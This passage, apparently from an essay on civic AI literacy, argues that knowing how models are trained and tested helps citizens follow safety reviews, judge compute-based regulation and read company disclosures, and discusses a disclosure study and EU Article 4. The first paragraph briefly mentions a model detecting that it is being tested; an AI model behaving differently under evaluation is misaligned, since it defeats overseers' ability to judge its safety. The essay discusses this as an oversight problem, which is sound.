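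Some knowledge of how AI works makes public issues such as METR's review easier to follow. Developers train a model rather than writing its aims into code, and then have to study its behaviour, and partly its internal workings, to find out what they have produced. A citizen who knows this can see why a company might be unsure whether its model is misaligned, while someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software may wonder why the company doesn't just read the code. The informed citizen can also see why the problem is worse if the model can detect that it is being tested, and why being incapable of much harm and having no aim to cause it are very different reasons for calling a model safe.

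Knowledge of this kind also helps people question laws and politicians. Under the Illinois law, the amount of computation used in training determines which models are regulated. A voter who knows what training is can ask whether that is a sensible measure of danger, and what happens when developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. A lesson that led more people to ask companies how they would know if they were wrong would be a success, even if average trust, as measured by a questionnaire, did not change.

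The evidence for these benefits is thin. Zhou and colleagues compared people who read about AI's risks with people who saw only a disclaimer. Among those who had done better on questions about language models, the people who read about the risks felt more confident about deciding when to rely on AI for health information. Among those who had done worse, they felt no more confident. Prior knowledge may help people use a disclosure, but the experiment measured only confidence, and confidence about AI is often misplaced. Lessons can also mislead citizens. A company that pays for a school course could explain neural networks accurately and never mention that its own safety evidence is weak.

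Educators could test the civic case by teaching some people how developers train and test models, then giving both them and an untaught group a company's safety summary and a critical outside review. If the lessons work, the people who took them should be better at explaining why the two documents disagree and what further evidence would resolve the disagreement.

European law does little to provide such lessons. Article 4 concerns people who work with AI, so it leaves out most citizens. Legislators suggested that governments could draw on an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools when helping employers train staff. Adults who neither use AI at work nor have a child at school may hear about AI mainly from the news and the companies that sell it.
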